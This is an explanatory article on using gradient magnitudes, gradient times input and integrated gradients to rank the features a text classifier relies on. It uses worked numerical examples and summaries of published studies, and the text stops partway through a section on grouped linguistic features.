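# What gradient magnitudes show about the features a text classifier relies on

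## Text classifiers, their features and four meanings of importance

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, or spam and legitimate e-mail. Most classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have already labelled. Training produces a long formula, and if the classifier is a neural network, nobody can tell from the formula why a text was put in a particular class. Researchers therefore look for indirect ways to find out which properties of a text matter to the output. One popular method, which takes little computation, uses the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. The method ranks inputs by the size of these rates. Whether the top-ranked inputs are the ones that matter to the classifier depends partly on what the inputs represent and partly on what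 one means by "matter".

### From scores to probabilities

Whatever a classifier takes in, its last steps are nearly always the same. It computes one raw score, the logit, for each class. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With two classes and logits s₁ and s₂, the probability of class 1 is

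exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Suppose a review gets a logit of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative". The exponentials are about 7.39 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits.

A researcher can take the gradient of the logit or of the probability, and the two can give different results for the same feature. A feature that raises both logits equally can have a large effect on each logit but has none on the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logits to generate images typical of a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

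### Two kinds of input

Some classifiers use measured linguistic features. A tagger labels every word with its part of speech, and a parser links each word to the word it depends on and names the link. In the sentence "She gave him a long answer", the tags are pronoun, verb, pronoun, determiner, adjective and noun. The parser makes "gave" the root of the sentence, "she" its subject, "answer" its object and "him" its indirect object, and it attaches "a" and "long" to "answer" as determiner and adjectival modifier. Dividing the count of each label by the six words in the sentence gives shares such as 0.33 for pronouns, 0.17 for adjectives and 0.17 for subjects. A few dozen such shares can be the classifier's whole input. This input leaves out the words themselves and their order, but each share has a name that a linguist would recognise.

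Neural models mostly start from embeddings instead. An embedding is a vector of numbers that the model stores for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and training adjusts these vectors along with the rest of the model. The film-review classifier of Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, had a vocabulary of 29,493 words and used ten numbers for each. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, used sixty numbers per word. They wrote that the behaviour of a network that runs on embeddings is much harder to interpret than that of older classifiers, which put weights on parts of speech and parse features that people can understand.

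A twenty-word sentence with sixty numbers per word has 1,200 inputs, so its gradient consists of 1,200 rates of change. Each rate means little alone, and researchers have to merge the sixty rates for each word into one score before they can interpret them. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that text consists of discrete tokens, unlike the continuous pixels of an image. A slight change to one coordinate of the vector for "good" therefore generally produces a vector that matches no word, whereas editing a long text could produce something like a slight change in its share of pronouns.

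### The partial derivative

A small linear classifier shows what the rates are. Let it separate personal letters from news reports by two features, the pronoun share x₁ and the adjective share x₂. The logit for "report" stays at 0, and the logit for "letter" is

s = 10x₁ − 4x₂ − 1.

For a text with a pronoun share of 0.20 and an adjective share of 0.10, the logit s is 2.0 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.6, which softmax turns into a probability of 0.65. If the pronoun share rises to 0.21 and the adjective share stays the same, the logit rises to 0.7. Dividing the 0.1 rise in the logit by the 0.01 rise in the feature gives a rate of 10. This is the partial derivative of the logit with respect to x₁, called "partial" because every other feature is held fixed. The partial derivative for adjectives is −4, so the gradient is (10, −4). The signs show the direction of each effect, but a ranking by magnitude drops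 them and keeps only 10 and 4.

In a linear model, the partial derivatives are the weights, which are the same for every text. Simonyan and colleagues began with this case, where it is easy to accept that a larger weight means a more important input, and then applied the same idea to deep networks. In a deep network the logit is a nonlinear function of the features, so the gradient differs from one input to the next. Near a given input, the new logit is roughly the old one plus the sum of each partial derivative times the change in its feature. The range over which this approximation is accurate depends on the model and the input, and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

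### Four questions under one word

People who call a feature important may have any of four things in mind.

*Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly. This is what a gradient measures, by definition.

*Contribution* is how much of one output is due to the feature, compared with a stated baseline. If the baseline for the letter classifier is a text with a pronoun share of 0.08, then a share of 0.20 contributes 10 × 0.12 = 1.2 to the logit. In a text with a share of 0.08, pronouns contribute zero, although the sensitivity is still 10.

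*Reliance* is how much the model's predictions or its accuracy change when the feature's information is taken away.

*Association* is a statistical relation between the feature and the true label. It needs no model at all, only labelled texts.

Even in a model with two features, a feature can be important in one of the four senses and not in another. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a minimal problem in which one feature equals the label minus a second feature, and the second feature is unrelated to the label. As a text example, let the label be +1 for a letter and −1 for a report, and measure pronouns (x₁) and length (x₂) as scores with an average of zero. Let x₁ = label − x₂, so that letters have more pronouns than reports on average, and longer texts have fewer pronouns than shorter ones of the same class. Length takes the values −2, −0.5,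 0.5 and 2 equally often in both classes. The best classifier adds the two scores and predicts "letter" if the sum is positive. Adding them cancels the effect of length, so the classifier recovers the label every time.

| Question | Pronouns (x₁) | Length (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution in one short letter (x₁ = 3, x₂ = −2), against an average text | +3 | −2 |
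| Reliance: accuracy lost when the average replaces the feature | 50 points | 25 points |
| Association with the label | yes | none |

Pronouns and length rank equally by gradient magnitude, but removing pronouns reduces the classifier's performance twice as much as removing length. In the labelled texts, length alone is useless for telling letters from reports. Length is what statisticians call a suppressor variable, a feature that helps only by cancelling noise in another feature.

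Making a text longer does not change the sum, as Haufe and colleagues also point out, because the pronoun score falls by as much as the length score rises. The partial derivative of 1 is correct, but it describes a change in length with the pronoun score held fixed, which never happens in this example.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) proposes narrowing the meaning of "important" so that a feature qualifies only if it has a statistical dependence on the label. The concern is for a clinician whose diagnostic model uses a patient's sex only to correct a blood marker that has different normal levels in men and women. If sex ranks high, the clinician may wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to sex. The proposal seems right for that clinician, but it would work badly for an engineer, because removing length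 from the letter classifier as "unimportant" would make it wrong on a quarter of all texts.

The relevant meaning of importance therefore depends on who is asking. A debugger looking at one bad prediction wants to know how much each feature contributed to it. A debugger with a broader suspicion, such as that a sentiment model leans on product names, wants to know which features the model relies on. Debuggers can usually also check the model directly. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) observe in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that developers often know more about how a model works than any explanation shows them, while people who use explanations to make decisions see the model only through the explanation.

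An auditor also starts by asking whether the model relies on a feature, typically one it ought not to use, such as the sex of a job applicant. The answer does not settle the audit. Haufe and colleagues note that a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute may be using the attribute as evidence about performance, or may be subtracting its influence from other features to ignore it. Telling these apart requires knowledge of the data, including the associations within it.

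A linguist mostly wants association, since they use the classifier to study the language. It is easy here to mistake one meaning of importance for another. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) plots the gradients of a politeness classifier over requests from Wikipedia. In one request, "help" had far larger gradients than "please" or "could you", and the paper suggests this is because such requests are essentially asking for help in a way that reduces social distance. That may well be true of Wikipedia editors, but the gradient measures how the network responds to small changes in a word vector. The claim about editors would need support from the labelled requests themselves.

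Sensitivity is useful to people who are about to make small changes and want to know which ones will affect the output.

### From power plants to film reviews

Gradient rankings were already in use in the early 1990s, when Guo and Uhrig (1992) trained a neural network on a year of heat-rate measurements from the Sequoyah nuclear power plant in Tennessee. According to *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks* (Steppe, 1994), they ranked the plant's variables by the mean absolute gradient, which is the absolute partial derivative of an output with respect to each input, averaged over all the known examples. The ranking was meant to show staff where efforts to improve efficiency would be worthwhile. Steppe also describes a related measure by Dennis Ruck, which sums the absolute derivatives over artificial inputs as well, moving each feature in turn through its whole range.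 This kind of analysis has continued outside language research, and *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) packages it as software for the statistics language R. The term "saliency map", later applied to gradients, first had a different meaning. *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (Mørch, Kjems and colleagues, 1995), which applied the method to brain scans, defined the saliency of an input as the change in the network's training error when that input is removed and the network retrained. This definition measures reliance, but the researchers had to approximate it because retraining once for each of tens of thousands of points in the brain was impractical.

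These early measures gave one score per feature for a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, argued for explaining single predictions, and defined the explanation as the gradient of the class probability at that input. Their main test was a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. They ranked the substructures by average signed gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures with a known mutagenic effect came near the top, and the five known to counteract such effects came near the bottom. Epoxides, one of the ten, generally raised the predicted risk, but their gradients in steroids were slightly negative, consistent with an immunity that chemists had already reported. The average had hidden this exception. The paper also notes that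 the method can fail when one class occupies the middle of a feature's range and the other occupies both ends. The probability of the first class then peaks in the middle, where the gradient is zero even though that feature alone determines the class.

Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient magnitudes to large image classifiers, and within a year Denil and colleagues had adapted the technique to film reviews, scoring words and sentences by gradient and keeping the top-scoring sentences as a summary. Li and colleagues then applied it to the embeddings of several sentiment models. Their definition treats two of the four meanings as one, because they write that the magnitude of the derivative measures how sensitive the decision is to one dimension of a word's embedding, and therefore how much that dimension contributes. One of their own results counts against this inference. Given "I hate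 the movie though the plot is interesting", a simple recurrent network had high gradients on the second clause and very low ones on the first. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone, with high confidence, as positive. The negative classification can only have come from the first clause. This is one sentence and one fairly weak model, but Li and colleagues themselves concluded that first derivatives only roughly approximate what each word contributes, and may not be enough where the model is highly nonlinear.

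## How a gradient becomes an importance score

A gradient describes one output for one text, and it can contain thousands of numbers if the model runs on embeddings. A published ranking has one number per word or linguistic feature. To turn gradients into a ranking, a researcher makes four choices, each of which can change the order: which output to differentiate, how to merge each token's derivatives, whether to keep their signs, and what to average over.

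### Logit, probability or loss

A researcher can differentiate any number the model computes. The usual choices are the logit of a class, the probability of that class, and the loss, which training reduces. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class.

The derivatives of the logit, the probability and the loss are easy to compare in the logistic model, a linear classifier with two classes, such as the letter classifier. It has a single logit s, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the probability of class 1 is p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). Let wᵢ be the weight of feature i, and let y be 1 for a text that belongs to class 1 and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the logit with respect to feature i is wᵢ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the probability is p(1 − p)wᵢ and that of the loss is (p − y)wᵢ.

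| Output | Derivative | Logit 0, y = 1 | Logit 6, y = 1 | Logit 6, y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | wᵢ | wᵢ | wᵢ | wᵢ |
| Probability | p(1 − p)wᵢ | 0.25wᵢ | 0.0025wᵢ | 0.0025wᵢ |
| Loss | (p − y)wᵢ | −0.5wᵢ | −0.0025wᵢ | 0.9975wᵢ |

At a logit of 6, the probability is 0.9975 and can barely rise further. The probability's gradient is about 1% of what it is at a logit of 0, while the logit gradient is unchanged. The loss gradient is also tiny if the prediction is correct, but almost as large as the logit gradient if the prediction is wrong.

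Within a single text, switching from logit gradients to probability gradients shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so the features keep their order. The order can change once a researcher averages over texts. Suppose a nonlinear model has the logit gradient (1, 3) at a text with a logit of 0, and (5, 1) at a text with a logit of 6. The average logit gradient is (3, 2), which ranks the first feature higher. The average probability gradient is about (0.13, 0.38), which ranks the second higher, because the text the model is confident about adds very little to the average. A ranking by probability gradients therefore mainly reflects borderline texts, and a ranking by loss gradients gives most weight to texts that the model gets wrong.

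Papers are not always clear about which output they used. *GrAInS* (2025) defines its token scores as gradients of the logit or the loss. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained small classifiers on the internal vectors of the language model BERT to detect properties such as verb tense. Their symbol for the classifier's output stands for a logit in one formula and a probability two formulas later. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) names its outputs but uses different ones for different methods. Its gradient scores use the logit of the next word, while its scores from erasing words use that word's probability. This difference in output may by itself cause some of the disagreement between such scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local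 Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a reporting checklist for studies of this kind that starts with the model and the exact output.

With several classes, one can also take the gradient of the difference between two logits, so anything that raises both equally cancels out. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes this approach, which comes from Yin and Neubig, and applies it to a language model's choice of "has" over "have".

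### One number per token

A measured linguistic feature, such as the share of pronouns, has a single derivative. A token has one derivative for each coordinate of its embedding, and researchers combine these into a single score in one of several ways. In an example with two coordinates, "plot" has the embedding (0.1, 1) and the gradient (3, 0), and "dull" has the embedding (1, −1) and the gradient (2, −2).

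| Token score | Calculation | "plot" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute derivatives | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| L2 norm | square root of the sum of squared derivatives | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Signed sum | sum of the derivatives | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Dot product | sum of each derivative times its embedding coordinate | 0.3 | 4.0 |

"Dull" scores highest by the L1 norm and the dot product, and "plot" by the L2 norm and the signed sum. The scores differ because they measure responses to different changes in the embedding. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can change per unit of distance the embedding moves. The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every coordinate can move by up to the same amount. In both cases, the direction that changes the output fastest usually doesn't lead to a real word. The signed sum is the response to raising all coordinates equally, which is arbitrary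 because the coordinates have no individual meaning.

The dot product measures how the output responds when the whole vector is multiplied by a number slightly above 1. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MASE*, estimate something similar without access to the model's gradients. They multiply the word vectors by random factors around 1 and fit a linear function to the changes in the predicted probability. They prefer this to replacing words because a text with a replaced word may be far from the original in embedding space.

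Papers sometimes give these scores names that don't match their formulas. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the mean of the absolute derivatives, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of coordinates and so ranks words in the same order. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) calls the sum of squares, without the root, the "L2 norm". *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also uses the sum of squares. Leaving out the root doesn't change the order of words within a text, but it can change their order when scores are averaged over texts. A word with norms of 1 and 5 in two texts has a lower average norm (3) than a word with 3.5 in both, but a higher average square (13 against 12.25).

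In some models, every token in a sentence has the same gradient norm. The classifiers of Mohebbi and colleagues take the average of a sentence's token vectors as input, so changing any one vector moves the average in the same way. Every token therefore has the same gradient, and neither the L1 nor the L2 norm can be used to rank them. They used the dot product of the gradient and each token's vector, which differs between tokens because their vectors differ. For verb tense, it picked out the endings "-s" and "-ed", which is plausible.

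No single way of turning a gradient into a score has proved best. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted tokens in the training data as shortcuts to the label and checked whether gradient scores would find them. On a set of film-review sentences, the L1 norm found single planted tokens with a precision of 0.96, compared with 0.28 for the mean of the signed derivatives. On toxic comments, the signed mean did better, with a precision of 0.59 compared with 0.29 for the L1 norm. The dot product reached 1.0 on both, but did less well when the shortcut depended on more than one token. Using the gradient of the logit instead of the probability did not change these results.

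### Signs, texts and classes

The usual formula for a global ranking is the mean absolute gradient:

importance of feature i = average of |∂s_c/∂xᵢ| over all texts and all classes c.

The absolute value prevents cancellation. In a sentiment classifier, "unpredictable" may have a derivative of +5 in reviews of thrillers and −5 in reviews of cars. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 5. The absolute average better summarizes how strongly the model responds, but it omits the direction, which the signed averages of Baehrens and colleagues kept. Absolute values also keep noise from cancelling. If a feature's derivative is normally distributed noise around zero with a standard deviation of σ, its mean absolute gradient approaches about 0.8σ, not zero, as more texts are averaged. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by publishing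 both averages.

The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. SmoothGrad adds random noise to an input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Taking absolute values before averaging produces a number that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

Averaging over classes changes nothing if the output is a probability and there are two classes, because the two probabilities sum to 1 and their derivatives differ only in sign. With logits or more than two classes, the score depends on whether it includes every class, only the predicted one or only the true one. Mohebbi and colleagues used the true class because they wanted to explain BERT's vectors rather than judge the classifier. Someone investigating a wrong prediction would more naturally start with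 the predicted class.

An average can also cover only part of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues find the texts closest to a given text in one of the model's hidden layers, then add to each word's score a weighted average of the scores of similar words in those neighbours. Their motivating example is a computer's product description, where the plain gradient may miss the memory size even though descriptions of similar computers indicate that it matters. The result is steadier than the gradient of one text and more specific than a global ranking, but it no longer describes the model's behaviour at that text alone. Pooling features into groups, such as all syntactic features, adds another round of averaging or summing.

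### Gradient times input

All the scores above except the dot product measure sensitivity. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its feature turns them into rough estimates of contribution. The justification is the linear approximation that holds near a given input, known as the first-order Taylor expansion. If feature i changes by δᵢ, then

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ δᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ,

with all derivatives taken at x. Now move every feature to zero by setting δᵢ = −xᵢ, and rearrange:

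f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The left side is the difference between the output for this text and the output for an all-zero input. The right side splits that difference into one term per feature, equal to the feature's gradient times its input value. For embeddings, a token's terms add up to the dot product in the table above.

The letter classifier had the gradient (10, −4) at a text with a pronoun share of 0.20 and an adjective share of 0.10. Gradient times input is 2.0 for pronouns and −0.4 for adjectives. The sum, 1.6, is the difference between this text's logit, 0.6, and the logit when both shares are zero, −1. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* leaves out the constant and treats the sum as an approximation of the output. This is right only if the output at zero is close to zero.

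The accuracy of the approximation depends on how much the gradient changes between x and the zero input. For a smooth function, the error is at most half the largest curvature along the line between them, times the squared distance. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so the terms add up exactly. Many networks consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If such a network has no added constants, multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The output then changes in a straight line from the zero input to x, so gradient times input adds up exactly there too. Sarpong and Commey are therefore too strict in giving the linear model as the only exact case. Most trained networks do have constants, and for them the zero input is usually too far from x for a linear approximation to be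 reliable.

Gradient times input also gives a score of zero to any feature whose value is zero. A classifier may label a text a news report because it has no pronouns, but the pronoun feature still scores zero. Using the average text as a baseline changes the formula to (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ, where bᵢ is the feature's average value. If the average pronoun share is 0.08 and the gradient is 10, the pronoun feature in a text with no pronouns scores 10 × (0 − 0.08) = −0.8.

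### Where the slope misleads

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show in a one-line example how far a slope can be from the effect of a large change. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, a flattening called saturation. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. For example, x could be the number of insults in a comment and f an abuse score that reaches its maximum at the first insult. With two insults, the zero gradient correctly shows that a small change in x would not affect the score, but it would be wrong to conclude that insults do not matter to the model.

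Gradient times input can also overstate an input's effect. The function ReLU(x − 1.9) has a slope of 1 at x = 2, so gradient times input is 2, but the output there is only 0.1 higher than at x = 0.

Two redundant cues produce the same flatness. Suppose a classifier detects complaints with the score

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ is 1 if an e-mail contains "refund" and x₂ is 1 if it contains "unacceptable". With both words present, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. This is the earlier example again, with x₁ + x₂ in place of x. Both partial derivatives are zero, and deleting either word leaves the score at 1. Deleting both words brings it down to 0, so together they decide the output completely.

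A global ranking, which averages gradients over many e-mails, can have the same problem. Suppose the classifier also uses a minor cue worth 0.1, and "refund" and "unacceptable" always appear together or not at all. In e-mails with both words, the minor cue has a gradient of 0.1 and the decisive words have gradients of zero. If most of the averaged e-mails are complaints like these, the minor cue's average gradient may approach or even exceed those of the decisive words.

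Differentiating the logit avoids the flattening that softmax causes at high confidence, but a logit can saturate too. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) makes this point with the example above and traces the problem to the nonlinear units inside the network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) looked for saturation in Inception, a trained image classifier, by raising the brightness of thirty random photographs from black to normal. The score of the top class levelled off in all thirty, and in most of them at about a fifth of normal brightness. The logits flattened as well.

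In a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the pixels with the largest gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those regions, the score for "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997, so the classification did not need those pixels. They hypothesize that important features have large gradients early in training, and that these gradients shrink once the model has learned the features well and the input is far from the decision boundary. If that is right, gradients will tend to understate the importance of the features that a model has learned best.

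### Integrated gradients

The remedy in both papers is to look at the gradient along the whole way from a baseline to the input, instead of only at the end. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Here b is the baseline input, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the input moves in a straight line from b to x. The integral is the average partial derivative along that line. The feature's score is this average multiplied by the feature's change from b to x.

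The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a slope of 1 from the baseline x = 0 to x = 1, and a slope of 0 from there to the input x = 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the integrated gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. With the two redundant cues, the sum x₁ + x₂ reaches 1 halfway between the baseline and the input, so each word has an average slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.5.

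In both examples the scores add up to the change in the output. This always happens, and the property is called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(b).

This is because the output along the line is a function of α alone, and by the chain rule it changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients, so the two are equal. The function has to be continuous, but it may have kinks as long as they have zero total length along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs and other common units meet this condition.

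In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true difference in the model's output, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. With a single point at the input and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer wanted. They found sensible cues such as "how many", but also the name "charles" as a cue for yes/no questions, which the model had presumably picked up from its training examples.

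Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same sum, but different paths can divide it differently among the features. The main argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Scores can also be averaged over several paths, as in the Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over all orders. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley–Shubik gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

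### Baselines for text

For measured features, the average text is a natural baseline. An all-zero text is not, because a real text cannot have a share of zero for every part of speech. The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's contribution. In a text with a pronoun share of 0.05, pronouns contribute +0.5 to the letter classifier's logit against a baseline of zero, but −0.3 against the average share of 0.08. Both numbers are correct for their baselines, so a contribution score has no definite meaning unless its baseline is given.

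Choosing a baseline is harder for embeddings, because it is unclear which vector represents the absence of a word. Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero vector. They admit that it is not a valid input to a text model, but argue that unimportant words tend to get short vectors in training, so a vector of length zero represents a complete lack of importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the embedding of the mask token, which replaces hidden words in the training of some models; the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts; and the average of all embeddings. All three of these baselines keep the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of the text, so these tokens get scores of zero.

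One criterion for choosing a baseline is that the model's output for it should be close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output for the actual text. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports an output of 0.05 for a sequence of 25 mask tokens and 0.80 for 25 padding tokens. With a single token, both outputs were far from zero, at 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding.

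A baseline is a more convincing stand-in for missing information if the model has learned to treat it that way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask embedding, which is convincing because its model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, usually have no such token. Zero vectors and padding are unfamiliar inputs to these models, and the path to the real text can pass through regions where training never shaped the model's behaviour. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models for this reason, but *GrAInS* found them the most reliable of several gradient methods for selecting the tokens used to steer such models. The method can therefore be useful in a particular application even if the path is questionable, though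 a good result in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another.

Some variants change the path. A discretized version follows a nonlinear route, on the grounds that the points on a straight line between two word vectors do not represent real text. A sequential version scores one word at a time, replacing it with the mask and holding the others fixed. This keeps the baseline closer to a normal sentence, but it brings back the problem of redundant cues. When "refund" is scored, "unacceptable" is present throughout and the classifier's score stays at 1, so "refund" gets an importance of zero, and "unacceptable" gets zero for the same reason.

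### A limit on complete and linear methods

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness guarantees nothing about the scores' ability to answer one common kind of question, namely how the output changes when a feature moves within a limited range around its present value. An example is whether the output rises or falls.

Three single-feature models illustrate the problem. All three output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2, so by completeness the integrated gradient is 1 for each.

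| Model | Integrated gradient at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

Near the input, the first model's output rises, the second's is flat and the third's falls. Someone who sees only the score of 1 cannot tell which model produced it.

The theorem extends this to many features and to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. Finally, the class of possible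 models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration within the range and continue as simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user has to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Any decision rule has a worst-case probability of being correct among the models of each kind. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof constructs, for any local behaviour and any score, a model that has both. This is possible because the model can rise or fall between the input and the baseline by whatever amount gives that score.

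The plain gradient does not depend on a baseline, and the theorem does not apply to it. It is more reliable than baseline-dependent scores for showing whether a model's output responds to a small change. Its answer is correct if the change is small enough, but how small depends on the model.

A worst-case result leaves open whether typical models behave like the ones in the proof. For a simple family of polynomials with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope in at least a quarter of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output responded much to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed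 close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was close to chance. None of the datasets was text. A classifier that uses a few dozen linguistic shares resembles the tables more than the images, so gradients may do comparatively well there, but this is an extrapolation.

Integrated gradients still correctly account for the difference in output between an input and its baseline, but the theorem means that a positive score does not prove that more of the feature would raise the output, or a zero score that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing for such effects directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough runs will reveal any effect above a chosen size with high probability. In their example, with ten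 pixels, a 5% change in value and a 1% change in output, a test using about 20,000 runs detects an existing effect more than 90% of the time and gives no false positives. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

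## Ranking groups of linguistic features

Linguists and clinicians often want to compare kinds of features, for example to learn whether a classifier responds more to grammar or to vocabulary. A gradient gives one number per input, so a researcher has to decide how to group the inputs and how to combine their scores. Two studies of classifiers that use measured linguistic features show that either decision can change which group ranks first.

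### Telling prompts from other text

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied prompts, the instructions that people type into systems such as ChatGPT, in *Large Language Model Prompt Datasets*. In a 2026 revision, they trained small neural networks for two tasks. The first, prompt filtering, was to distinguish prompts from general text, such as blogs and Wikipedia articles. The second, domain routing, was to sort prompts into business, medicine, coding, finance and creative writing, with 1,200 prompts from each domain.

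The inputs came from spaCy, a software library that tags and parses text. One network received the shares of 18 parts of speech, another received the shares of 45 dependency labels (the names of the links between words), and a third received all 63. For filtering, the 63 features gave an F1 score of 0.822. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of flagged texts that really are prompts) and recall (the fraction of prompts that get flagged). A network given sentence embeddings reached about 0.90. For routing, the average F1 over the five domains was 0.902 with the 63 features and 0.971 with embeddings, compared with 0.20 for guessing. Parts of speech alone reached 0.850 on a separate test split.

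Their importance score is the mean absolute gradient of the logits, averaged over all classes and over the training texts.

| Task | Features | Five largest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Parts of speech | whitespace 0.766, pronoun 0.468, adverb 0.461, noun 0.394, proper noun 0.346 |
| Filtering | Dependency labels | unresolved 0.616, meta 0.544, attribute 0.529, auxiliary 0.492, subject 0.474 |
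| Filtering | All 63 | subject 0.648, whitespace 0.640, attribute 0.622, pronoun 0.594, preposition 0.561 |
| Routing | Parts of speech | whitespace 2.07, X 0.871, proper noun 0.829, numeral 0.812, noun 0.661 |
| Routing | Dependency labels | unresolved 1.85, root 1.26, compound 0.747, numeric modifier 0.634, auxiliary 0.507 |
| Routing | All 63 | whitespace 1.69, root 1.11, X 0.961, unresolved 0.639, noun 0.602 |

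"Whitespace" is spaCy's SPACE tag, which is common in numbered steps, bullet lists and blocks of code. "Unresolved" is the label "dep", used for a grammatical link the parser could not classify. X is the tag for words that fit no other category, many of which the tagger does not recognize. An attribute is a phrase like "a doctor" in "She is a doctor". "Meta" is a rare label for inserted material.

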